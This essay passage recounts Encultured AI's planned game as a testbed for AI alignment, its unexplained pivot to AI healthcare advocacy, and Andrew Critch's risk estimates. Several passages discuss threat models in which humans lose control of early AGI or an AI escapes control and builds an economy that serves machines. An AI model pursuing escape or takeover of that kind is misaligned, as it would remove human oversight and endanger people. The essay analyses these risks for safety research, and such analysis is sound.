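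Another participant suggested specific measures, such as whether the AI stays inside a set area, keeps villagers safe and leaves other players' chests alone. The proposer replied that an explicit rule becomes part of the game, like the ghosts in *Pac-Man*, and obeying it shows only skill. The proposer wanted to know whether the AI grasps things nobody has told it. The other participant answered that most current alignment work does consist of keeping systems within set limits. A developer would want to test both whether an AI obeys stated limits and whether it grasps what has been left unstated. The tree house falls under the second test, as does most of what Encultured meant by life-aligned helpers.

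The proposer's biggest doubt was that language models have read a great deal about *Minecraft*, including how to behave on other people's servers, so their good behaviour in the game might come from what they read on forums. Someone replied that bad behaviour would still be informative, since an AI that behaves badly in a familiar game will probably behave worse in an unfamiliar one. The proposer wished for games that could be made more or less unfamiliar, so that researchers could train an AI on mildly unfamiliar ones and find the point at which it stops behaving well.

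This is a good argument for inventing a new game, though Encultured AI didn't make it when it announced its own. An AI can't have been trained on strategy guides for an unreleased game. That advantage would fade if the game succeeded, because thousands of players would soon be writing about it online.

Researchers were still asking for better test worlds in 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for proposals, called the lack of realistic and reproducible environments a bottleneck for research on the safety of many interacting agents. It asked for populations of leading models that interact over long periods, with memory, money, tools and ways to communicate. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reported a similar argument for long tests in rich environments to learn how groups of AI agents will function in real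 workplaces.

More realism may not be enough. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 conference paper, argued that toy experiments with current language models can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. It proposed studying particular properties of agents, including some that appear only when agents interact, instead of acting out the classic dilemmas of game theory. A game world could still be useful for that, but researchers would have to use it to test narrower questions, such as whether an AI keeps a promise after getting a better offer, rather than whether the AI is safe.

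### The missing combination

The other groups showed that people will play with AI, that many AIs can share a world, and that agents can pass customs to one another. They made much less progress on scoring an AI by what the players think of it, since even the *Overcooked* experiments used players' ratings alongside a score for making soup. None of the groups had to attract paying players, and none combined all five main parts of Encultured's plan.

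| Project | Human players | Several AIs together | Lasting shared culture | Players' endorsement as the score | Paying public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Overcooked* experiments | Yes | No, one AI partner at a time | No | Partly, ratings in one study | No |
| Melting Pot | No | Yes | No, only fixed conventions | No | No |
| Cicero in the online league | Yes | No | No, separate anonymous games | No | No |
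| Project Sid | No | Yes | Partly, among AIs | No | No |
| Concordia contest | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| SIMA 2 | Yes, giving instructions | No | No | No | No |
| Encultured's plan | Planned | Planned | Planned | Planned | Planned |

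## Why the game was not released and how the company turned to healthcare

No one has published an account of what happened to Encultured AI's game. Outsiders can't tell how much of it the team built, whether a prototype ever ran, or when the work stopped. The only available evidence is the company's job forms, its advertising names and a few remarks by Critch, which place the move to healthcare between August 2022 and the summer of 2024.

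### From August 2022 to 2026

When Encultured AI announced the game, it was hiring, and its website listed a game developer among the staff. The record after that is patchy, and some dates are firmer than others:

| Date | Event | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | The company announces the game and invites job applicants | Firm |
| March 2023 | The company raises money, apparently still as a game company | One unconfirmed database entry |
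| January 2024 | Critch becomes chief executive of HealthcareAgents | One staff directory |
| About August 2024 | A reader notices on the company's blog that it has moved to healthcare | Approximate |
| October 2024 | Critch explains why he works on healthcare | Firm |
| March 2026 | A waitlist for patients and clinicians is online | Firm |

The March 2023 entry, from VCBacked, describes Encultured as a video game company. The site may have kept an old description, so this doesn't prove that anyone was still working on the game that spring.

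The January 2024 date comes from The Org, a site that publishes staff directories. The site dates Critch's role at Encultured AI to December 2021, which agrees with the year he gives himself. Nothing else on record confirms January 2024, though it fits with what the reader noticed that summer. A new job title marks the start of the new business but doesn't show when work on the game ended. The team may have dropped the game months earlier, or kept a few people on it for a while afterwards.

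Encultured AI also does business as HealthcareAgents and BayesMed. Its *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* lets patients express interest in advocacy services and clinicians in support services. On the form, the company tells visitors that they may have come from an advertisement with one of the service names it is "experimenting with". It uses HealthcareAgents, BayesMed and Encultured most often, and CureWith, HealthyWith, HealWith and MedThrough less often. Since it is trying out seven names, the company is probably still working out who its customers are and how to reach them.

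Visitors who fill in the form also agree that "Encultured AI, PBC" may contact them. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, and the company's own use of the abbreviation removes most of the doubt about its legal form.

In an undated job application form, HealthcareAgents described itself as a small start-up with a lot of building to do. It was looking for a business development manager and expected new staff to spend three days a week at its main office in Berkeley. Applicants didn't need to know how to program, but they could mention experience with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and a language model answers from them. They could also send a critique of the statistics in a published research paper. Both skills are relevant to the company's work of reading medical records and studies for clients.

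Critch lists his full-time job as chief executive of Encultured AI, HealthcareAgents and theMultiplicity.ai. According to *theMultiplicity.ai*, a listing on the software marketplace G2, users of the last product ask a question once and get a combined answer from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They can see where the models agree and disagree, and use commands to rank options and make estimates. The starter plan costs $5 a month after a free trial. The product brings several AI systems together, as the game might have done, but the systems only answer questions and don't share a world or bargain over resources. Their agreement can also be misleading, because their developers trained them on much of the same text.

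By March 2026, Encultured AI was offering help with healthcare, mostly to clients in the United States, and thought it might expand to other countries. There are no public figures for its patients, revenue or medical results. The waitlist could mean that more people want the service than the staff can handle, or that it has barely opened.

### A game without a public design

Some readers of the 2022 announcement expected the project to fail. The most pessimistic estimated about an 80% chance that the founders would be shocked by the difficulty and their own lack of readiness, and give up within a year. This reader had found a lot about the AI on the company's website, but nothing about what players would do and no job opening for a game designer.

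The reader based this forecast on personal experience. They had wanted to make games since the age of eleven but had never managed to build even a small prototype. They had also joined several enthusiastic teams of beginners, two of them led by professional software developers, and all had failed within a month or two. This is fair evidence about beginners, but it may not apply to a company that can hire people. Another commenter pointed out that Critch had several successful projects behind him, though none were games.

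Someone then pointed out that the team page listed a game developer. The forecaster admitted overlooking this person but stayed pessimistic because it was still unclear what the game was about. This was reasonable, since nothing in the announcement showed that anyone had decided what players would do in the game and why they would want to. Those decisions are a designer's job, while a developer makes the game work, though one person may do both in a small studio.

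Experience with ordinary games might not have been enough either. The commenter who designs mixed-motive games had warned that a new genre takes much more design work, because its makers have to discover what the challenge is, why players would enjoy it, and how to convey both. This commenter had built a basic game engine and could have helped with the design, but hadn't applied for a job because the website didn't suggest that the company knew how hard design was. Encultured may therefore have missed out on at least one capable designer because it hadn't shown a design.

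The 80% forecaster suggested that the founders build AI for existing studios' games in return for permission to study alignment there. Another reader recommended talking to the team behind Veloren, an open-source multiplayer game whose developers work on it mostly as a hobby. Using an existing game would have saved the founders from inventing one, but they would have given up control, since a studio could end the experiments if they annoyed paying players. Studios did later want AI characters built with outside companies' technology, so with four years of hindsight, building AI for their games was probably the better plan.

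It is unclear whether the 80% forecast was right. The one-year period it covered ended in August 2023, and Critch's healthcare role began in January 2024 if the directory is right. If the team worked on the game until January, the project lasted about seventeen months and the forecast was wrong. If the team stopped in the summer of 2023 and spent the autumn planning a new business, the forecast may have been right, although there is no evidence about whether anyone was shocked.

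Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. So the reader did either very well or quite badly, and only the company knows which. The looser prediction, that the founders would not release a game, has held up for more than four years.

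### Why the company changed course

Two short first-hand accounts describe the change. The company wrote on its blog that it had begun as a gaming-oriented research company whose immediate goal was to learn about how people and AI interact, for benefits well beyond entertainment. Since then, it had "considered healthcare as a likely next step for us after gaming."

This makes the change sound like the second stage of a plan. That is partly true, since the founders nearly chose healthcare in 2022, but Encultured made the change without having released a game. It had earlier described a "singular focus on video game development" and expected its platform to be a testbed for the growing number of researchers who would take up safety work over the next decade or so. It dropped that plan within about two years.

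Critch gave the other account in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He wrote that after trying game theory and then caretaking games, he was addressing multipolar risks "now in the real-world economy with healthcare as a focus area." He gave no reason for leaving games. Neither account mentions a failed prototype, a shortage of money or a disappointing test with players.

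The best-supported explanation is a change of priorities. In 2024 Critch wanted to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines. He included entertainment among them, so that goal alone did not require leaving games. But he had become warier of entertainment. In 2022 the founders thought progress in video games might help stabilise relations between states. Two years later, Critch thought China or the United States might see the other's progress in entertainment or education as a threat, because of propaganda, while progress in healthcare would alarm nobody.

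Faster progress in AI may have contributed too, though Critch didn't give it as a reason. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the game was announced. By October 2024, Critch gave AGI a 20% chance of being developed in 2025 and an 80% chance by the end of 2029. On that schedule, a game that needed years to find an audience might not be ready until after the systems researchers most wanted to test had arrived. Better language models also made it practical for a small company to sell a service that reads medical records, which would have been much harder in early 2022.

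The case for a shortage of money is weaker. If the unconfirmed $4.1 million is right, and each employee cost $200,000 a year, the company could pay ten people for about two years. That might be enough for a small game, but it seems low for a multiplayer world with its own physics engine, servers to run and experiments to supervise. However, if the company raised money in March 2023, as the database lists, it still had funds that spring, and nothing on record shows that it ran out later.

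Encultured showed the public no design for the game in 2022 and did not release the game afterwards. The team may have struggled to build it, or may have built a promising prototype and then found something it preferred to do. The most likely explanation, though only a guess, is a mixture of the two: the game was slow and difficult to develop, and the founders chose an alternative that they had always liked and that new technology had made easier.

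About two years after the announcement, a reader asked Critch for a postmortem and for his opinion on whether another team should take up the idea, perhaps starting from Encultured's designs and prototypes, which the reader assumed existed. The thread contains no answer. A new team would need to know what went wrong. If the founders couldn't make the game fun, another team could run the experiments in someone else's game. If they ran out of money, a grant might be enough. But if they let people play with an experimental AI and the people hated it, or the researchers learned nothing, the problem is with the idea itself.

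### What the service does for a patient

In 2024 a reader told Critch that the description on the HealthcareAgents website was vague, and asked him to walk through what the company did for a patient. He described these steps:

1. The patient hires the company to collect their medical records in one place.
2. The company researches a health question for the patient.
3. It helps the patient prepare good questions about that research for a doctor's appointment.
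4. Afterwards, the patient can delete their data from the company's systems, or hire the company again for more research or other help.

The staff use AI tools for this and build them as they work. Critch compared the company with PicnicHealth, which he described as matching patients with clinical trials, and said his own company did more general research and advocacy.

Suppose a man has kidney disease, and his hospital, family doctor and pharmacy each keep separate records. If those records were in one place, a language model might flag that one doctor has prescribed a painkiller that another doctor's lab results suggest is risky for him. The staff would look up the relevant studies, and the man could ask about changing the drug at his next appointment. The doctor would still decide, which limits the harm from a mistake in the research, as long as the doctor has time to check it and the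 man doesn't stop taking the drug on his own.

The records might also contain an early sign of an inherited disease that he never asked about. Telling him may burden him with knowledge he would have declined, but if the AI stays silent, it decides for him what he should know. Critch thinks healthcare is an excellent industry for alignment research because it raises many such problems. An AI has to take care of people while respecting their autonomy and informed consent, and he thinks researchers have to face these challenges even to decide what alignment with humanity means.

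Healthcare came second to games in 2022 mainly because privacy rules made data hard to get. The new service largely avoids this obstacle because patients who want help have good reason to release their own records, and US law gives them a right to copies. Critch also said that the company did not train AI on sensitive patient data, so it doesn't need large numbers of strangers to agree to share their records.

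But the founders had originally wanted data to learn about human values from many people. A company that researches one patient's question and then lets the patient delete the file loses much of that opportunity. It can still learn from clients' complaints, and Critch's wording allows training on less sensitive material, such as ratings of the research. The promise of deletion covers only the company's own systems. If the tools send records to other companies' language models, those companies' terms would govern any copies they hold.

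Encultured has many competitors. Axios (2025) reported that several start-ups were offering to build patients an AI advocate if they handed over their medical records, and that venture capital firms were investing millions in companies that sold such guidance by subscription. Competition may push all of these companies to work less carefully. Patients find it hard to judge the guidance they get because a confident report can delight them even when it is wrong, whereas players know at once whether a game is fun.

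After changing its business, the company kept its interest in caretaking and its idea that health means something similar at every scale. Its blog described a vision for 2027 and beyond called "artificial general healthcare", technology that could repair damage to cells, organs, individuals and perhaps groups of people. The company suggested that the theory needed to heal an autoimmune disorder, in which the body attacks itself, might not be so different from that needed to heal a breakdown in a society. It wanted to be a contributing member of a well-functioning whole and did not expect to control anything as large as a society. Critch has likewise called immunology an excellent model for combining security with local autonomy. Patient advocacy is very different from this vision, and the company has not published a method for getting from one to the other.

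The experiments planned for the game have no obvious successor. A company can use a health service to study how one set of tools treats one patient at a time, but not whether an AI slowly changes a community's customs or what happens when many systems with different owners compete for the same resources. Mistakes are also more serious in healthcare because they can harm real patients, whereas a company can undo damage in a game, such as a burnt village, by restoring a backup.

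### Critch's argument about industry

Critch's reasons for choosing healthcare have more to do with the economy than with experiments. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he estimated about a 15% chance that humanity survives the development of AI. He attributed 35 of the remaining 85 percentage points to losing control of one of the first AGI systems. He placed 28 of those 35 points between 2024 and 2030, in scenarios where everyone would be dead before 2040.

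The other 50 points came from industrial dehumanization, his term for the gradual replacement of industries that serve people by industries that serve machines. He placed 40 of these points between 2030 and 2040. The last people would die between 2040 and 2050, from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three.

Critch counts the two risks separately. If an AI escapes control and then builds an economy without people, he counts the deaths under the first risk. The 50 percentage points therefore fall entirely within the 65% of futures in which humanity survives its first AGI systems, where the chance of dying out anyway is 50/65, or about 77%.

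This explains his priorities better than the headline figure does. Eliminating only the first risk would raise humanity's chance of survival from 15% to 23%, if the 77% stayed the same, while eliminating only the second would raise it to 65%. He also thinks far more people already work on the first. However, these numbers are personal judgements that other people have little way to check. Critch wrote that his AGI forecast came from years of research and a decade of private forecasting, and that he didn't expect debate to change it.

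The mechanism is the production web he described in 2021, but here he paid more attention to the people who would let it happen. He calls their attitude successionism, the acceptance of machines as a successor species even though this means human extinction within our lifetimes. He expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the process while it made them more powerful, until they died too. Some would do so for the sake of a transhumanist future, or because they regard AI systems as humanity's children or love one as a partner. Others would do so out of anger at humanity's treatment of the environment, past cultures and other species. He also included people who care only about themselves or their own group, and people fixed on short-term goals.

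He concluded from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt all right about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. That is worrying if true, but these conversations weren't a survey, and people say things about human extinction in conversation that they wouldn't act on. His last two groups also fit his definition badly, since a shortsighted executive may never have foreseen extinction, let alone accepted it. But those groups may be the largest, in which case the problem is mostly ordinary selfishness and inattention, which societies have some experience regulating.

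Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Critch's remedy is for humanity to capture regulation as a special interest group, with machines as the opposing interest. Industries that make their money from living people have a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive and well. They would also have to get a large enough share of the gains from AI, over roughly the following five years, for people's collective abilities to keep pace with the machines.

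He sees a role for social movements that celebrate humanity and for laws that require human involvement in industry, and thinks successful businesses would support both. He prefers healthcare businesses, partly for reasons that don't depend on the theory. Good care gives people more years of healthy life, and he would find the work rewarding even if humanity were doomed. He hoped to begin research on extending life between 2027 and 2030, and said he would be content even if only some of these efforts succeeded.

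When asked why he did not work full-time on a 35% risk of losing control within a few years, Critch replied that he still spent one to one and a half days a week on it. He believed he was good at anticipating problems five or more years ahead, and one problem he foresaw was the possible elimination of the healthcare industry in the 2030s.

### Whether industries that serve people could hold their ground

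One reader asked how people would keep regulation on their side without the economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that he had no model for that, because avoiding extinction almost by definition requires keeping some power over machines. He thought people still had some power in healthcare because they are its final consumers. He wanted to preserve that influence and gave the effort about a 15% chance of success, the same chance he gave human survival.

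That answer is candid, but it doesn't explain where consumers would get their money. Patients influence hospitals because they, their employers, their insurers or their governments pay. In an economy that no longer needed human workers, most people would depend on property, pensions or taxes on machine industries. All of these depend on laws that those industries would have an interest in changing. A health industry could lobby to protect its customers' incomes, but if customers lost their incomes first, it would have less money for lobbying every year.

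The same reader doubted that the slow scenario would happen, because technology that could run a whole economy without people could also kill them much faster. Critch agreed that if everyone were dead by 2035, the most likely cause would be a loss of control. But his slow scenario runs until 2050, which gives people time to become dependent on an economy they no longer direct.

Other readers thought that healthcare would be too small. Machine industries can copy their workers and expand quickly, so they might use up land, energy and materials until anything specific to humans was negligible. Someone defended Critch by pointing out that he sorts industries by whom they serve, so hospitals run by AI would still exist for people. This clears up a misunderstanding but doesn't answer the objection, because those hospitals would still need electricity, which machine industries might use up. Critch's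 answer is that the human economy must get rich early enough to keep up, but he didn't estimate how rich. A health sector that grew quickly for five years could still fall behind a machine sector that doubled every few months after that.

Another reader thought that lack of political support was the wrong thing to worry about, since people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. They would lack agreement that extinction is coming and that a particular policy would prevent it. AI that helps people reason and reach agreement could help them agree on both, and in the slow scenario they would have years to use it. This seems more direct than building up one industry and hoping that its lobbyists reach the right conclusions, but it assumes that the people in power will listen to what the AI helps them find out.

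Another proposal would suit healthcare well. Many countries already reserve certain decisions for licensed doctors, lawyers and auditors, and governments could extend such rules to more industries and refuse to license machines. The proposal's author conceded that this would slow growth. Critch's account of regulatory competition suggests a worse problem, because companies could move to countries that don't require licences. Still, a legislature could vote on this proposal, unlike most of the theory.

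Another health company might not make any difference. One reader observed that so many people work in healthcare that it is hardly neglected, and the start-ups offering AI advocates support the point. Healthcare is already among the largest industries in rich countries and has powerful lobbies. If commercial self-interest is enough to make the industry defend humanity, it will do so without HealthcareAgents. Otherwise, the small Berkeley company could help by giving the industry a purpose it lacks, but it would first have to become influential.

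The most damaging criticism came from a commenter who said the division between the two economies was drawn at a suspiciously high level of abstraction. Critch describes health, at any scale, as sustaining oneself, living in harmony with others and having flexible boundaries. The commenter replied that machines need healthcare in that sense too. A data centre has to sustain itself and keep intruders out, and an industry that learned to keep any complex system healthy could sell its services to both economies. If healthcare means only repairing human bodies, it does belong to the human economy, but the commenter expected technology that could copy and restore human minds to make most of it unnecessary.
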